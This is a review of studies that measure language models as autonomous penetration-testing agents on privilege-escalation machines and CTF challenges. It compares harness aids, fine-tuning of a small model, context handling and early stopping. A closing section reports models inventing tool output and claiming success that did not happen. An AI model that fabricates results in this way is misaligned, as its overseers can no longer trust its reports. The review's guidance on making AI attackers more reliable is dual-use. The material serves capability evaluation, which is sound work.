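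Some hints misled the models. When a hint mentioned a periodic backup script, all the models looked for a file literally named "backup". On another machine, Llama 3.1 8B identified the weakness but declined to use it, because the hint referred to "bad" programs and the model took that as a warning.

### Which aids made the difference

To separate the effects of the five aids, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what each contributes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with every combination of the aids and gave it hints throughout. Retrieved passages reach the model only through the reflection step, so retrieval has no effect without reflection, and only 24 of the 32 combinations differ in practice. The most informative ones are listed below.

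| Aids given in addition to hints | Machines solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2 (17%) |
| Checklist | 2 (17%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5 (42%) |
| Shortened history | 6 (50%) |
| Reflection | 6 (50%) |
| Reflection and reasoning | 7 (58%) |
| Reflection, reasoning and shortened history | 7 (58%) |
| Reflection, reasoning and retrieval | 8 (67%) |
| All five | 8 (67%) |

Probst and colleagues write that small models could not act on hints because they lacked knowledge of penetration testing, which retrieval and the checklist then provided. Their ablation gives that claim little support, because the number of machines Llama 3.1 8B broke into rose from two of the twelve to seven without retrieval or the checklist. Once told where to look, it apparently knew enough to break into those seven at least once in three attempts.

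Even retrieval's net gain of one machine is uncertain. With retrieval added to reflection and reasoning, the model solved two machines it had not solved before but failed on one it had. It solved each of these three machines in only one of its three runs, and one of the two gains came in round 39 of 40.

The full set of combinations allows a better comparison, because it includes pairs that differ in only one aid. On average, reflection adds 2.1 machines, and it adds at least one in every pair. Reasoning and the shortened history add about 0.8 each. Retrieval adds 0.25, though its effect ranges from a gain of one machine to a loss of two. The checklist lowers the average by half a machine.

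The ablation doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant, because every run included a hint, which is itself knowledge. The checklist is a guide to where to look, and the hint had already given the model that information, so the checklist could hardly have helped. Measuring the checklist's value would require repeating the ablation without hints.

Retrieval led models to call tools that were not installed on the machine. Small models also often issued several commands at once, so the harness searched the library using a jumble of outputs. In preliminary runs, putting the retrieved passages directly into the request for the next command worsened results, so the researchers routed them through reflection instead. The ablation therefore tests only one library and one way of connecting it.

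Reference material also showed little benefit in earlier work by Happe and colleagues. Without hints, GPT-4-Turbo solved five machines when given long extracts from a guide to privilege escalation and eight when not given them. However, it had twice as many rounds without the extracts, and it needed the extra rounds for one of the eight machines. Happe and colleagues suspected that smaller models would benefit more from the extracts because they store less knowledge, but the text did not fit into Llama 3's context window. Retrieval got around that limit but helped Llama 3.1 8B little.

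Whether the ablation supports the coherence explanation depends on what the other three aids do. Reflection alone adds four machines and reasoning alone adds three, but together they add five rather than seven, so they seem to correct many of the same errors. These are presumably errors made by acting without thinking about what the last command returned. They occur within a single step, so a model could make them without losing track of anything over a long run.

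The shortened history is a more direct test of memory because it adds no knowledge and does not prompt the model to think more. Used alone, it raised the score from two machines to six. It still lists everything the model has tried but leaves out the old output, which may make repetition easier to avoid. The published scores do not show whether repetition fell.

A full context window is a less likely cause of the small models' failures. Their prompts grew when the researchers added the aids, because without them the models had issued few usable commands and received little output. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini had been using 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, and the aids brought most of their prompts below 4,000. In the earlier study, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on eight machines instead of four when it had a much larger window and twice the rounds. Better models may need the space more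 because their commands return more useful output.

With only three runs per machine, a difference of one or two solved machines is weak evidence. If a model solves a machine in one run out of three on average, the machine has a 70% chance of counting as solved. The top score in the ablation is also the best of 24 noisy results, so it probably benefited from luck.

The jump from two machines to eight is much harder to attribute to luck. With all five aids added to the hints, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on six more machines and still succeeded on the original two. If gains and losses were equally likely, all six changes would go the same way once in 32 times. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar jump. Probst and colleagues claim no statistical significance, and 12 machines chosen by one research group are a narrow sample of privilege escalation, let alone of hacking.

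### Finding a weakness and recognising it

Probst and colleagues conclude that small models are limited more by finding vulnerabilities than by exploiting them. With the aids but no hints, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solved only two machines, because they still lacked the information in the hint. Without hints, no model solved any of the three machines that leave login details exposed. The checklist did not include searching files for passwords, so the aids could not have prompted the models to do so.

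The researchers also write that no model, including GPT-4o, searched files for passwords without a hint. This claim is too strong, because GPT-4o solved a machine of this kind unaided in their tests.

GPT-4-Turbo did better in the earlier study. When the harness made it summarise what it knew about the system after every command, it solved eight machines without hints instead of four, including three with passwords in files. It evidently knew to look there but did so only when it had to summarise. The same step did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo and reduced Llama 3 70B's score from three machines to one. A summary probably helps little if the model writing it cannot tell which facts matter.

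In 7 of the 12 cases, small models located the weakness but ignored it or failed to exploit it. One could call that a failure of exploitation, which seems to conflict with the emphasis on discovery. The two findings are consistent only if discovery includes recognising that what was found is useful, which is how Probst and colleagues use the word. Under their definition, a model that sees a weakness but doesn't recognise its use has not discovered it.

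Linux lets certain programs run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. Most programs on a list of these are harmless standard ones, but on one machine the list also contained a program that should not have been there. According to Probst and colleagues, every model obtained the list and reasoned correctly about this class of weakness, but then concentrated on the harmless entries. GPT-4o still solved the machine unaided in round 12, and WhiteRabbitNeo solved it in round 2 with the aids, so some models recovered from the mistake or avoided it.

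This could be a lapse of attention, since the entry was in the output and the models had the knowledge to look for that kind of entry. Happe and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo, when summarising a list of the same kind, marked the dangerous entry as unusual. So at least one model could recognise such an entry when it had to comment on the list.

The cause could also be a lack of knowledge, because an unusual entry stands out only to someone who knows what is usual. One human tester in the earlier study dismissed a standard program because he had "seen it on many systems". GPT-4-Turbo and novice human testers on the same machines commonly tried every entry in turn. The novices were presumably paying attention but lacked the experience to tell which entries to skip.

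The ablation suggests that Llama 3.1 8B could find the dangerous entry once something directed its attention there, but probably lacked the exact technique. Given a hint pointing to the right class of weakness, the model came close in six of the combinations without retrieval, choosing the right line of attack but getting the command slightly wrong. It solved the machine with only two combinations, both of which included retrieval: the full set of aids, and reflection and reasoning with retrieval. These are very few runs on one machine, but they are the study's best evidence that retrieved knowledge helped.

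Neither explanation involves forgetting. The model had just received the output containing the entry and could have missed it as easily in the first round as in the thirtieth. Some failures that a transcript reader would label "ignored output" are therefore unrelated to long-horizon coherence.

All the models in the comparison date from 2024. The paper by Probst and colleagues builds on Probst's 2025 diploma thesis, which already reports the scores of 67% and 83%. They expect newer models to reason step by step on their own, which would make prompts to do so redundant. They think these models will still need help connecting their reasoning to a tool's output. They see no reason to expect much more security knowledge, since privilege escalation has been well documented for decades.

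Those are forecasts based on an ablation that tested only one model. A newer small model, such as the 4-billion-parameter one in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, may need a different mix of aids.

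## A 4-billion-parameter model trained on some kinds of weakness and tested on another

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the same 12 machines. They had trained it on most of the kinds of weakness that the machines contain and withheld one kind entirely. All 12 attacks are fairly short and run under the same limits, so the clearest difference between the withheld kind and the others is whether the model had practised it. The study is therefore close to an experiment on security knowledge, although its purpose was to build a good small agent.

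The researchers ran each model ten times on every machine, 120 runs in all, without hints about individual machines. A run could last 60 rounds, but the main score is the share of runs that gained administrator rights within 20 rounds. This is stricter than the pass@3 scores of Probst and colleagues. The harness confirms each success with a random secret that only the administrator can read, so a model can't pass just by claiming success.

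### Keeping the test machines out of the training

Happe and colleagues first described the 12 test machines in 2023, and a model that had seen their passwords and file names might break in from memory. To prevent this, Normann and colleagues trained their model on practice machines that a program generates in ten families, each built around one kind of weakness. User names, passwords, file locations and file contents vary between practice machines. The researchers kept the test machines' values out of the practice machines, then searched the training records for them and found none. They chose between versions of the model using a separate set of practice machines with different values, and used the test machines only for the final evaluation.

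These precautions cover only the training that Normann and colleagues did. The text Qwen3 4B was originally trained on may have included descriptions of the test machines. But that would probably have raised the original model's score too, so it is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

Ten of the 12 test machines contain a weakness from one of the practice families. An eleventh lets the user run every command as administrator without a password, whereas the nearest practice family allows this for only one program. The twelfth gives the user too much control over containers. Each container has its own files and administrator, but a user with that much control can obtain administrator rights on the computer itself. Normann and colleagues kept this family of weakness out of the practice machines.

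### What the training changed

Qwen3 4B went through two stages of training. In imitation training, it learned from records of a larger model's successful attacks. In reinforcement learning, it attempted attacks itself, and the training strengthened the behavior that led to success. The table compares its results with those of models that went through neither stage.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
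|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation training | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B after both stages | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

The original model's score is already high for its size. Unaided models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from 2024 each solved one of these machines in three attempts. The newer tests also allowed a context window four times as large and several commands per round, so the higher score isn't due only to the model.

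In the Qwen3 series, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one, probably because the smaller model is a later revision. Letting the models reason before they acted raised Qwen3 8B's success rate from 20.0% to 30.8% of runs, and Qwen3 14B's from 27.5% to 51.7%. Reasoning gives a model no new information about weaknesses, so Qwen3 14B must already have had the knowledge for many of the attacks it failed to complete without reasoning.

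After both training stages, Qwen3 4B succeeded in all ten runs on each of the ten machines whose weaknesses it had been trained on. It also succeeded in all ten runs on the eleventh, whose weakness is a broader version of one of those. It succeeded in only two of ten runs on the container machine, whose weakness belongs to the one family that the researchers had withheld from training.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with only ten runs on the container machine. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 6% and 51%, while the model succeeded in all 110 runs on the other machines. The perfect scores slightly overstate the model's reliability, though. In a later set of 240 runs with the same instructions, the trained model failed 24 times within 20 rounds. If those runs covered the machines evenly, the container machine accounts for at most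 20 of the failures, so at least four happened on machines that the model had solved every time before.

The two successes also show that the model had at least some of the necessary knowledge. It is more like Model C than Model B in the 20-step example, because Model C could sometimes guess its missing step. Three runs chosen at random from the ten include at least one success 53% of the time. So under the scoring that Probst and colleagues used, the container machine would have counted as solved about half the time, and the study's main result could easily have disappeared.

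### Inside the failed runs

The model found the opening in all the failed runs that Normann and colleagues inspected. In most of them it also gained administrator rights, but only inside a container it had started, which doesn't count as success. It treated those rights as progress but never used them to gain the same rights on the computer it was supposed to break into. It kept starting containers and trying login details.

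One failed run lasted the full 60 rounds. The model discovered in round 1 that it could control containers. In round 6 it tried the first half of a workable way out, but it never tried the second half. It went back to launching containers and testing credentials for the rest of the run.

Someone labelling this transcript could reasonably record that the model abandoned a plan in round 6 and repeated failed commands in much of what followed. The model seems to have had a good idea, lost track of it and got stuck, as the coherence explanation would predict.

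Normann and colleagues suspect that the original model lacked a necessary ability. The model detected the weakness without trouble, so they attribute its failure to difficulty completing the escape and recovering from ineffective actions. Solving this machine requires understanding how containers work and how controlling them can indirectly give control of the computer, which none of the practice families taught. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that sometimes occurs, and after imitation training alone the model had failed all ten of its runs on this machine.

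On that reading, the model dropped its plan in round 6 because it could not identify the next step, then repeated itself because it could not produce a better command and the harness kept requiring one.

An earlier version of the paper includes a transcript from a differently trained Qwen3 4B on the same machine, where the role of memory is easier to judge. In its first message, the model listed containers among the things that can often lead to control of the computer. In round 2, it noticed that it had access to them but dismissed this as not immediately useful. In round 5, after several wrong passwords, it reconsidered the containers, concluded that the container software did not seem to be running, and returned to guessing passwords for the rest of the run.

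The model remembered its finding and mentioned it again three rounds later. Its mistake was to misjudge how useful the finding was in round 2, when it had very little to keep track of. Its opening remark about containers may show only that it could repeat a general fact, perhaps from its instructions, which mentioned containers as a possible route. Knowing that fact was evidently not enough for the model to act on it. Most of the transcript is password guessing, which began after the decisive mistake.

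The best evidence that knowledge matters here is that Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all ten runs on the container machine without any of the researchers' training. The attack is therefore not unusually difficult for every model. But Gemma 4 31B has almost eight times as many parameters as Qwen3 4B and may be both more knowledgeable and more coherent, so its success on one machine doesn't show whether knowledge or coherence explains the difference.

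On the other 11 machines, Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 87 of 110 runs, while the trained Qwen3 4B succeeded in all 110. If the models differed only in how well they kept track of a task, the one that did this better should have done at least as well as the other on every machine. Since each model did better than the other on at least one machine, the result must also depend on what the attack involves and what the model has learned about it. Gemma 4 31B is also relevant to transfer because the researchers ran it in a compressed form chosen to fit the memory of a top-end consumer graphics card.

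### Twenty rounds and sixty

DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that needs data-centre hardware, failed very differently. It succeeded in 52.5% of its 120 runs within 20 rounds and in 92.5% within 60. On three machines, none of its 30 runs succeeded in the first 20 rounds, but at least 21 of them must have succeeded by round 60, because only nine of the 120 runs were still unsuccessful by then.

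The longer runs show that DeepSeek V3.2 could break into those three machines, but slowly. A test stopped after 20 rounds might have suggested that it lacked the knowledge. Part of the delay may come from measuring in rounds, because one round can contain many commands. In one successful run, the trained Qwen3 4B issued nine reconnaissance commands in its first round. A model that issued one command per round would need nine rounds for the same work.

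On the container machine, extra time raised the trained Qwen3 4B's successes only from two to three. A steep rise with more time might indicate that a model knows enough but makes slow progress, while a flat line might indicate that it lacks a necessary piece of knowledge.

The later set of runs complicates this. It covers four of the models, with 240 runs each under the standard instructions. The table's last column shows what percentage of the runs that were still unsuccessful after round 20 succeeded by round 60.

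| Model and machines | Success within 20 rounds | Success within 60 rounds | Late successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, all machines | 52.5% | 92.5% | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| Gemma 4 31B, all machines | 80.4% | 89.2% | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| Qwen3 4B, original, all machines | 42.1% | 47.5% | 13 of 139 (9%) |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation training, all machines | 80.8% | 82.5% | 4 of 46 (9%) |
| Qwen3 4B after both stages, all machines | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 of 24 |
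| Qwen3 4B after both stages, container machine only | 20% | 30% | 1 of 8 |

The line is nearly flat for every version of Qwen3 4B, including the original model, whose failures were spread over many more machines. More time also didn't turn any of the fully trained model's 24 unsuccessful runs into a success, and at least four of those runs probably involved weaknesses it had practised. The flat line therefore shows that this small model rarely recovers after 20 rounds without success, whatever got it stuck, and not just on the withheld family.

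That could still be due to a lack of knowledge, because a model with few ideas runs out of them early. Or the model may stick with an approach without noticing that it isn't working. For the trained versions, a third possible cause is that their training runs were shorter than 60 rounds, so they had no practice at the later stages of a long attempt. DeepSeek V3.2's steep rise is easier to interpret than the flat lines, because a model that eventually succeeds must have had, or found, the knowledge it needed.

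### What else the training may have taught

Training taught the model both facts about weaknesses and how to carry out an attack, which makes the comparison between practised and withheld families of weakness harder to interpret. Normann and colleagues say that imitation training gave the model knowledge of exploits and taught it to issue valid commands, while reinforcement learning taught it to use that knowledge efficiently.

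The second stage made its largest gains on two machines. Successful runs rose from five out of ten to all ten on a machine with a weak administrator password, and from four to ten on one with an insecure scheduled task. The model had already seen successful attacks on both kinds of weakness during imitation training, so much of the improvement probably came from carrying out attacks more reliably. One reported success on the scheduled task took some coherence, though over a very short run: the model found the task in round 1, studied it in round 2, prepared the attack in round 3 and had administrator rights in round 4.

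In the later runs, the researchers varied only the standing instructions that tell a model how to work. The original Qwen3 4B succeeded in 42.1% of runs with the detailed version, 25.4% with a version that asked for efficiency and added a short checklist for reasoning before each action, and 21.7% with little more than a statement of the task. The efficiency version presumably removed no security knowledge, yet the score fell by almost 17 points. After both stages of training, the three scores were between 88.3% and 91.7%. The trained model apparently no longer needed to be told how to proceed, which is an improvement in its working habits.

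*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) found a similar effect after training a model on randomly varied capture-the-flag challenges from 50 families of algorithms. On challenges the model had not seen, pass@8 rose from 0.35 to 0.88. The paper links the improvement to reliable, structured use of tools, which would help with puzzles of any kind. However, new challenges can closely resemble the old ones, so the result doesn't show how far such habits carry over to unfamiliar material.

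The result on the container machine gives a partial answer. The trained model still failed there, despite its improved working habits. If the original model had lacked only general working habits, the training should have helped there almost as much as elsewhere. This is the study's strongest argument that the model lacked knowledge, and it depends on a single family.

Containers may also be a special case. On the other machines, a model succeeds once it gains administrator rights. On this one, it can gain them inside a container and receive output that looks very much like success. A model could mistake this for success because it doesn't understand containers, or because it loses track of which computer it was meant to control, which would be a failure to keep the goal in mind. The researchers' description of the runs fits either explanation.

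Retraining the model with each family withheld in turn would show whether the low score comes from the missing training or from something particular to containers. If the score on every withheld family fell to two in ten, that would be strong evidence that the model fails because it lacks knowledge. Another test, which needs no retraining, would be to pause a failed run after the model has gained rights inside a container, add one sentence explaining why they are not enough, and let it continue. If the model then finished the attack, it would have been missing that piece of understanding, but a return to its loop would point to some other problem. Normann and colleagues report neither experiment.

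Even with those experiments, results from the 12 machines could show little about coherence over long attacks. The trained model succeeded in 78.3% of runs within five rounds and in 90.8% within ten, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at both points. Most of its successful runs ended before it had many findings to remember. A model that loses its findings after 20 or 30 rounds could score just as well on these machines and still fail an attack where it needs, in round 40, a password it found in round 5.

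## A hundred runs per model, and what the agent was allowed to remember

Memory matters more against a target with several services than on the 12 privilege-escalation machines, because what the agent finds on one service may help it break into another. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) built such a target and had four models attack it 100 times each.

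The target server ran three services: a web shop open to database injection, a remote-login service with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a file of login details. A run was a full success if the model exploited all three within 25 rounds. The standing instructions named the tools to use and listed the phases of the attack in order, so the models needed less security knowledge than they would against an unfamiliar system.

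Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini ran in the cloud. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, an open-weight coding model that fits on one consumer graphics card when compressed, ran locally. The table shows how each model's 100 runs ended.

| Model | Full success | Declared finished too early | Gave up within three rounds | Reached the round limit | Provider error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
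| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56 | 21 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 52 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

Claude's 39 failures all came from overload errors on the servers of Anthropic, its developer. The harness did not retry after these errors, and an earlier draft of the paper wrongly described the interruptions as safety refusals. Claude succeeded in all 58 runs without such an error.

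Gemini's eight early exits followed a scan suggesting that the server was offline. The server was online but ignored one common type of probe, an obstacle Gemini got past in its other 92 runs. GPT-4o mini declared the job done too early in 21 runs, but in 49 of its 56 successful runs it continued until the round limit after exploiting all three services.

Erdem classified none of the 400 runs as stuck in a loop, but this is weak evidence that these models don't loop, because the harness prompted them to stop repeating themselves when three replies in a row began with the same text. It also prompted them to move on after three rounds in the same phase of exploitation.

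### Stopping with work left to do

Qwen2.5-Coder 14B declared 52 runs finished too early, and in 51 of them it had exploited one or two services. Most often it got into the file server and stopped without attacking the web shop or the remote-login service. It gave up on another 20 runs within three rounds, so it ended 72 of its 75 failed runs itself.

A lack of knowledge is unlikely to be why the model stopped. It exploited the web shop in 44 runs, the remote-login service in 42, and all three services in 25, which gives a pass@10 of about 95% for all three. The model resembles Model A in the 20-step example, which could do every step but not reliably.

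Forgetting does not obviously explain the failure either, because the harness kept the model's whole history, the instructions listed the phases the model skipped, and its runs averaged only 12 rounds. The model seems to have lost sight of the goal even in these short runs, treating a partial success as the end of the task instead of checking its progress against the instructions. The harness may have contributed by prompting the model to move on to the next phase, and it accepted every declaration that the work was complete.

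Large models also stop early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) reports this for two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The models had up to 2,000 rounds to turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. Under the original rule, a run ended when the model gave a reply that called no tool, and more than 90% of each model's runs ended that way before the rounds ran out.

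In separate runs, the harness prompted the models to continue whenever they stopped, and summarised the history when it grew too long. DeepSeek's average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 out of 16 milestones, and MiMo's rose from 3.0 to 5.4. Most of the benefit came early. DeepSeek gained 1.57 milestones per run between rounds 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between rounds 501 and 600, by which time it was trying to stop in 42% of rounds.

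Benkraouda and colleagues had less success when they pushed Codex to continue, but they counted only complete solutions, whereas Kang and colleagues also counted partial progress. Erdem's harness never prompted Qwen2.5-Coder 14B to continue after the model declared the work complete. Some of the model's 52 early finishes might have become full successes if the harness had flagged that a service was left.

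### Login details from the file server

Qwen2.5-Coder 14B took login details from the file server and tried them on the remote-login service in 57 runs. GPT-4o mini did so in 49, and Claude and Gemini never did. The instructions did not suggest reusing the login details this way.

In the abstract, Erdem writes that this reuse appeared only where the harness kept the most history, but that does not fit the design described later in the paper. The harness kept the full history for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, but only the instructions, the opening message and roughly the last five exchanges for all three cloud models. GPT-4o mini, which reused login details in 49 runs, therefore had the same limit as Claude and Gemini, which never reused them.

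The order of attack is a better explanation. Claude and Gemini generally followed the instructions, which put the file server last. They tried to guess the remote-login password before they had seen the file containing login details, so they had none to reuse. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and GPT-4o mini usually went to the file server first, in 63 and 82 runs respectively. A model needs only a short history if it tries a password soon after finding it.

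Erdem acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of history from differences between models, because no model ran with both a short and a long history. If anything, the success rates suggest that history mattered little on this target, since Claude completed every uninterrupted run with only the last five exchanges in its history, while Qwen2.5-Coder 14B did worst with every exchange in its history.

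### When the harness discards a fact

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) provides better evidence that a harness can cause context loss, because it tested the same model with different amounts of history. In short artificial tasks, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, saw a fact early on and later had to pick it out of ten options. One version of the harness kept the full history, and another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, which no longer included the fact when the model had to choose.

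With the full history, the model was right in all 200 tasks. With the shortened history, it was right in 15 of 200, about what guessing would achieve. When it had the shortened history but could look up the deleted fact, it did so and was right in all 200. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, showed the same pattern, except that it declined to guess. Someone reading only the transcripts could have blamed the models for forgetting a fact that the harness had deleted.

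Inviting GPT-6 Luna to take notes raised its score only from 7.5% to 28.5%. Summaries combined with notes worked well for facts the model had worked out from clues (92%), but much less well for facts it had been shown (43%). Lencevicius treats that comparison as exploratory, but it is still a warning for hacking, because a password in a file is a fact the model is shown.

A hacking agent can often reopen the file, but only if it identifies the file as potentially useful, whereas the harness in the artificial tasks explicitly offered the lookup. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a penetration-testing system that ran as one long session and had lost its early evidence by the time it wrote its report. According to the paper, the context window gives the agent no way to distinguish forgotten material from material that never existed.

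*The Impact of Context Window Constraints on ReAct Agents*, a bachelor's thesis (Kose, 2026), varied how much history each model could keep while working on actual security puzzles. Three large models attempted 50 cryptography challenges with history limits of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. When a model reached the limit, the harness deleted the oldest messages but always kept the instructions. Kose left out the hardest categories so that failures would be less likely to come from missing knowledge.

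More history helped up to a point. Gemini 3 Pro solved eight more challenges with 16,000 tokens of history than with 8,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 36% of challenges with 8,000 tokens and 44% with 32,000, but neither it nor GPT-5.1 improved further at 64,000. DeepSeek's gain amounts to four challenges and could partly be luck, since each model tried each challenge only once per setting.

Loops occurred at every history length, so deleted history cannot be their only cause. Kose argues that very long histories do harm because the model starts to imitate its own failed attempts. Subtle tool-use errors did rise from 8 cases at the shortest setting to 23 at the longest. But runs with more history also lasted longer, which left more room for errors. Success rates also levelled off rather than falling.

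The shortest setting is about the size of the context window that Probst and colleagues gave their local models, so small models may lose useful findings in the same way. But a shortened history helped Llama 3.1 8B in their experiments, perhaps because it still listed every command. Kose's harness also deleted the record of what the model had tried. Keeping a model's earlier replies can also hurt its performance on tasks other than hacking. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 34 cases in which a model succeeded only without its earlier replies and 5 in which it succeeded only with them.

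### Handing over to a fresh agent

A harness can also replace the history with a summary. *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHAP, in which an agent writes a compact report of its position, its findings, what it has tried and what remains unexplored. A new agent then takes over with the instructions and all the reports so far, but not the raw history. The handover happens when the agent asks for it or the history passes 30,000 tokens.

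They tested CHAP with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, on 11 targets with a limit of 220 rounds. The success rate rose from 27.3% without CHAP to 36.4% with it, or from three targets to four in each of two runs. That is eight successes instead of six in 22 attempts. Dividing the 14 successes at random between the two sets of 22 attempts would give a split at least this uneven about three times in four.

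Over both runs, each version solved five of the 11 targets at least once, and four of those five were the same. The experiment gives no sign that CHAP made more targets solvable, and Vangeli and colleagues call their results preliminary.

The saving was clearer, with average token spending per target falling 32.4%, from $1.02 to $0.69, mostly because failed attempts became cheaper. Successful attempts cost more with CHAP ($0.37 instead of $0.27) and took about 102 rounds instead of 82. Vangeli and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to details lost in the handover, which meant the new agent had to reorient itself.

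They suggest that CHAP may help more with models that have smaller context windows or handle long histories poorly. That would include many small models, but they did not test any. A small model would also have to write the summaries itself, unless a larger one did it. In experiments by Happe and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B gained nothing from writing summaries.

Summaries can carry forward mistakes as well as findings. Kang and colleagues found that their models often wrote in their summaries that some part of the exploit was impossible. After such a summary, DeepSeek tried to stop again after 66 rounds on average, compared with 116 after other summaries. In 10.6% of the cases they examined, DeepSeek later achieved what it had called impossible.

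They then had the harness request a new summary whenever the model kept trying to stop, and told the model to record such judgements as unproven. MiMo's milestone coverage, combined across three runs, rose from 53.3% with ordinary summaries to 67.0%. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, so changing how the harness handled the history was enough to let the model use more of that knowledge.

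### Failures within ten rounds

Better memory would not prevent every repeated error. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026), who works for the security consultancy TrustedSec, describes failures by six models, the smallest with 24 billion parameters, on web challenges limited to five or ten rounds. The harness had no memory management and an 8,192-token context window. Nearly all the failed runs used up their rounds.

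Qwen3 32B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder failed most often, and both tended to repeat inputs that had not worked. On one challenge, the web application rejected an input in the wrong format. Models that could not interpret the error message sent the same input until they ran out of rounds. They had just received the message, so forgetting it was not the problem.

Qwen3-Coder could correctly describe how a user might exploit weak access controls to open another customer's shopping basket, but in practice it repeatedly opened its own. McGrath calls this a gap between knowledge and execution. However, describing an attack is a weak test of security knowledge, and the model may not have recognised that it had opened the wrong basket.

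Qwen3.5 27B also failed all 256 attempts at extracting data from a database through a series of dependent requests. McGrath suspects that the harness's lack of memory caused the failures. The round limit may have mattered just as much, because some of these attacks recover the data one character at a time.

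## Invented tool output and false reports of success

Lencevicius's harness deleted facts from the history, but a history can also contain events that never happened. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a word that covers at least four errors with different causes.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented tool output | The model requests a login and writes "Login successful" itself, before the tool has replied |
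| Non-existent command or tool | The model calls a function that the harness does not offer |
| Misread output | The tool returns an ordinary string and the model takes it for the flag |
| Unsupported claim of success | The model reports working login details although no login has worked |

The 2024 paper on EnIGMA, an agent for capture-the-flag challenges, named invented tool output "soliloquizing". The agent writes both its actions and made-up replies to them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) still lists the term in its entry for EnIGMA, next to a success rate of 13.5% on NYU-CTF. That rate alone doesn't show how many of the failures soliloquizing caused.

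Some models call non-existent tools much more often than others. *AttackPilot* (2025), a paper about an agent that attacks machine-learning services, reports these calls only in certain models, including Mixtral and Llama 3.1, and says that using stronger models such as GPT-4o reduced the problem. Llama 3 8B made the same error on the Linux machines. These calls waste rounds, but the harness can reject them and return an error message that explains why. Invented tool output is more dangerous because nothing in the history marks it as false.

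### How a model comes to write the tool's reply

Commands and output alternate in a transcript, so once the model has written a command, the most likely continuation is that command's output. The model will write that output itself unless something stops it.

The harness normally has to stop the model before it writes a tool's output itself. Many harnesses set a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. Without one, the model may follow its command with a plausible reply, and perhaps another command and reply after that. The harness may then run the first command, the last one or none at all.

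If the invented reply stays in the history, the model receives it in the next round in the same form as a real one. After the false login in round 13 of the practice-server example, the model might try a command that only an administrator can run, get an error, and spend several rounds looking for a fault in the command.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured a closely related error in 13 models. The tasks used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, so they required no security knowledge. The harness set no stop sequence. If a reply contained both a tool request and a final answer, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request.

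Among the nine models that Gurram classes as proprietary, 469 runs in the main comparison ended without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a request and a final answer in the same reply, for example asking for the weather and then reporting it.

Gurram detected invented results with a fixed rule instead of a judge's impression. A run counted if the log contained no tool output but the answer stated a result that only a tool could have supplied. Two language models used as a check also flagged nearly all the cases the rule flagged, but one of them flagged many more that the rule had missed. The rates in the table are therefore minimums.

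| Model | Runs without a tool call | Runs with an invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% | 0% |
| Hermes 3, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

Each model made 200 runs, except GPT-4o, which made 50. A model's size does not predict how often it invents results. Qwen2.5 7B and Hermes 3 are almost the same size, yet one never invented a result and the other did so in at least 85 runs. On average, the open-weight models invented results in 16.5% of runs and the proprietary models in 13.2%, but with only four open-weight models, this difference could easily be chance.

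How often a model skipped the tool predicts the rate much better, and how often it skips depends partly on the harness. Qwen2.5 14B called a tool in 61% of runs here but in 93.5% when it could use function calling, an interface with a dedicated format for tool requests. The simulated tools do not seem to cause the problem. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models, the rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

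This matters for transfer, because a better harness can prevent much of the error without changing the model. If the harness discards everything the model writes after its first command, invented output never reaches the next round. Someone running a small model at home can make that change as easily as a laboratory can.

### What a false result does to the rest of the run

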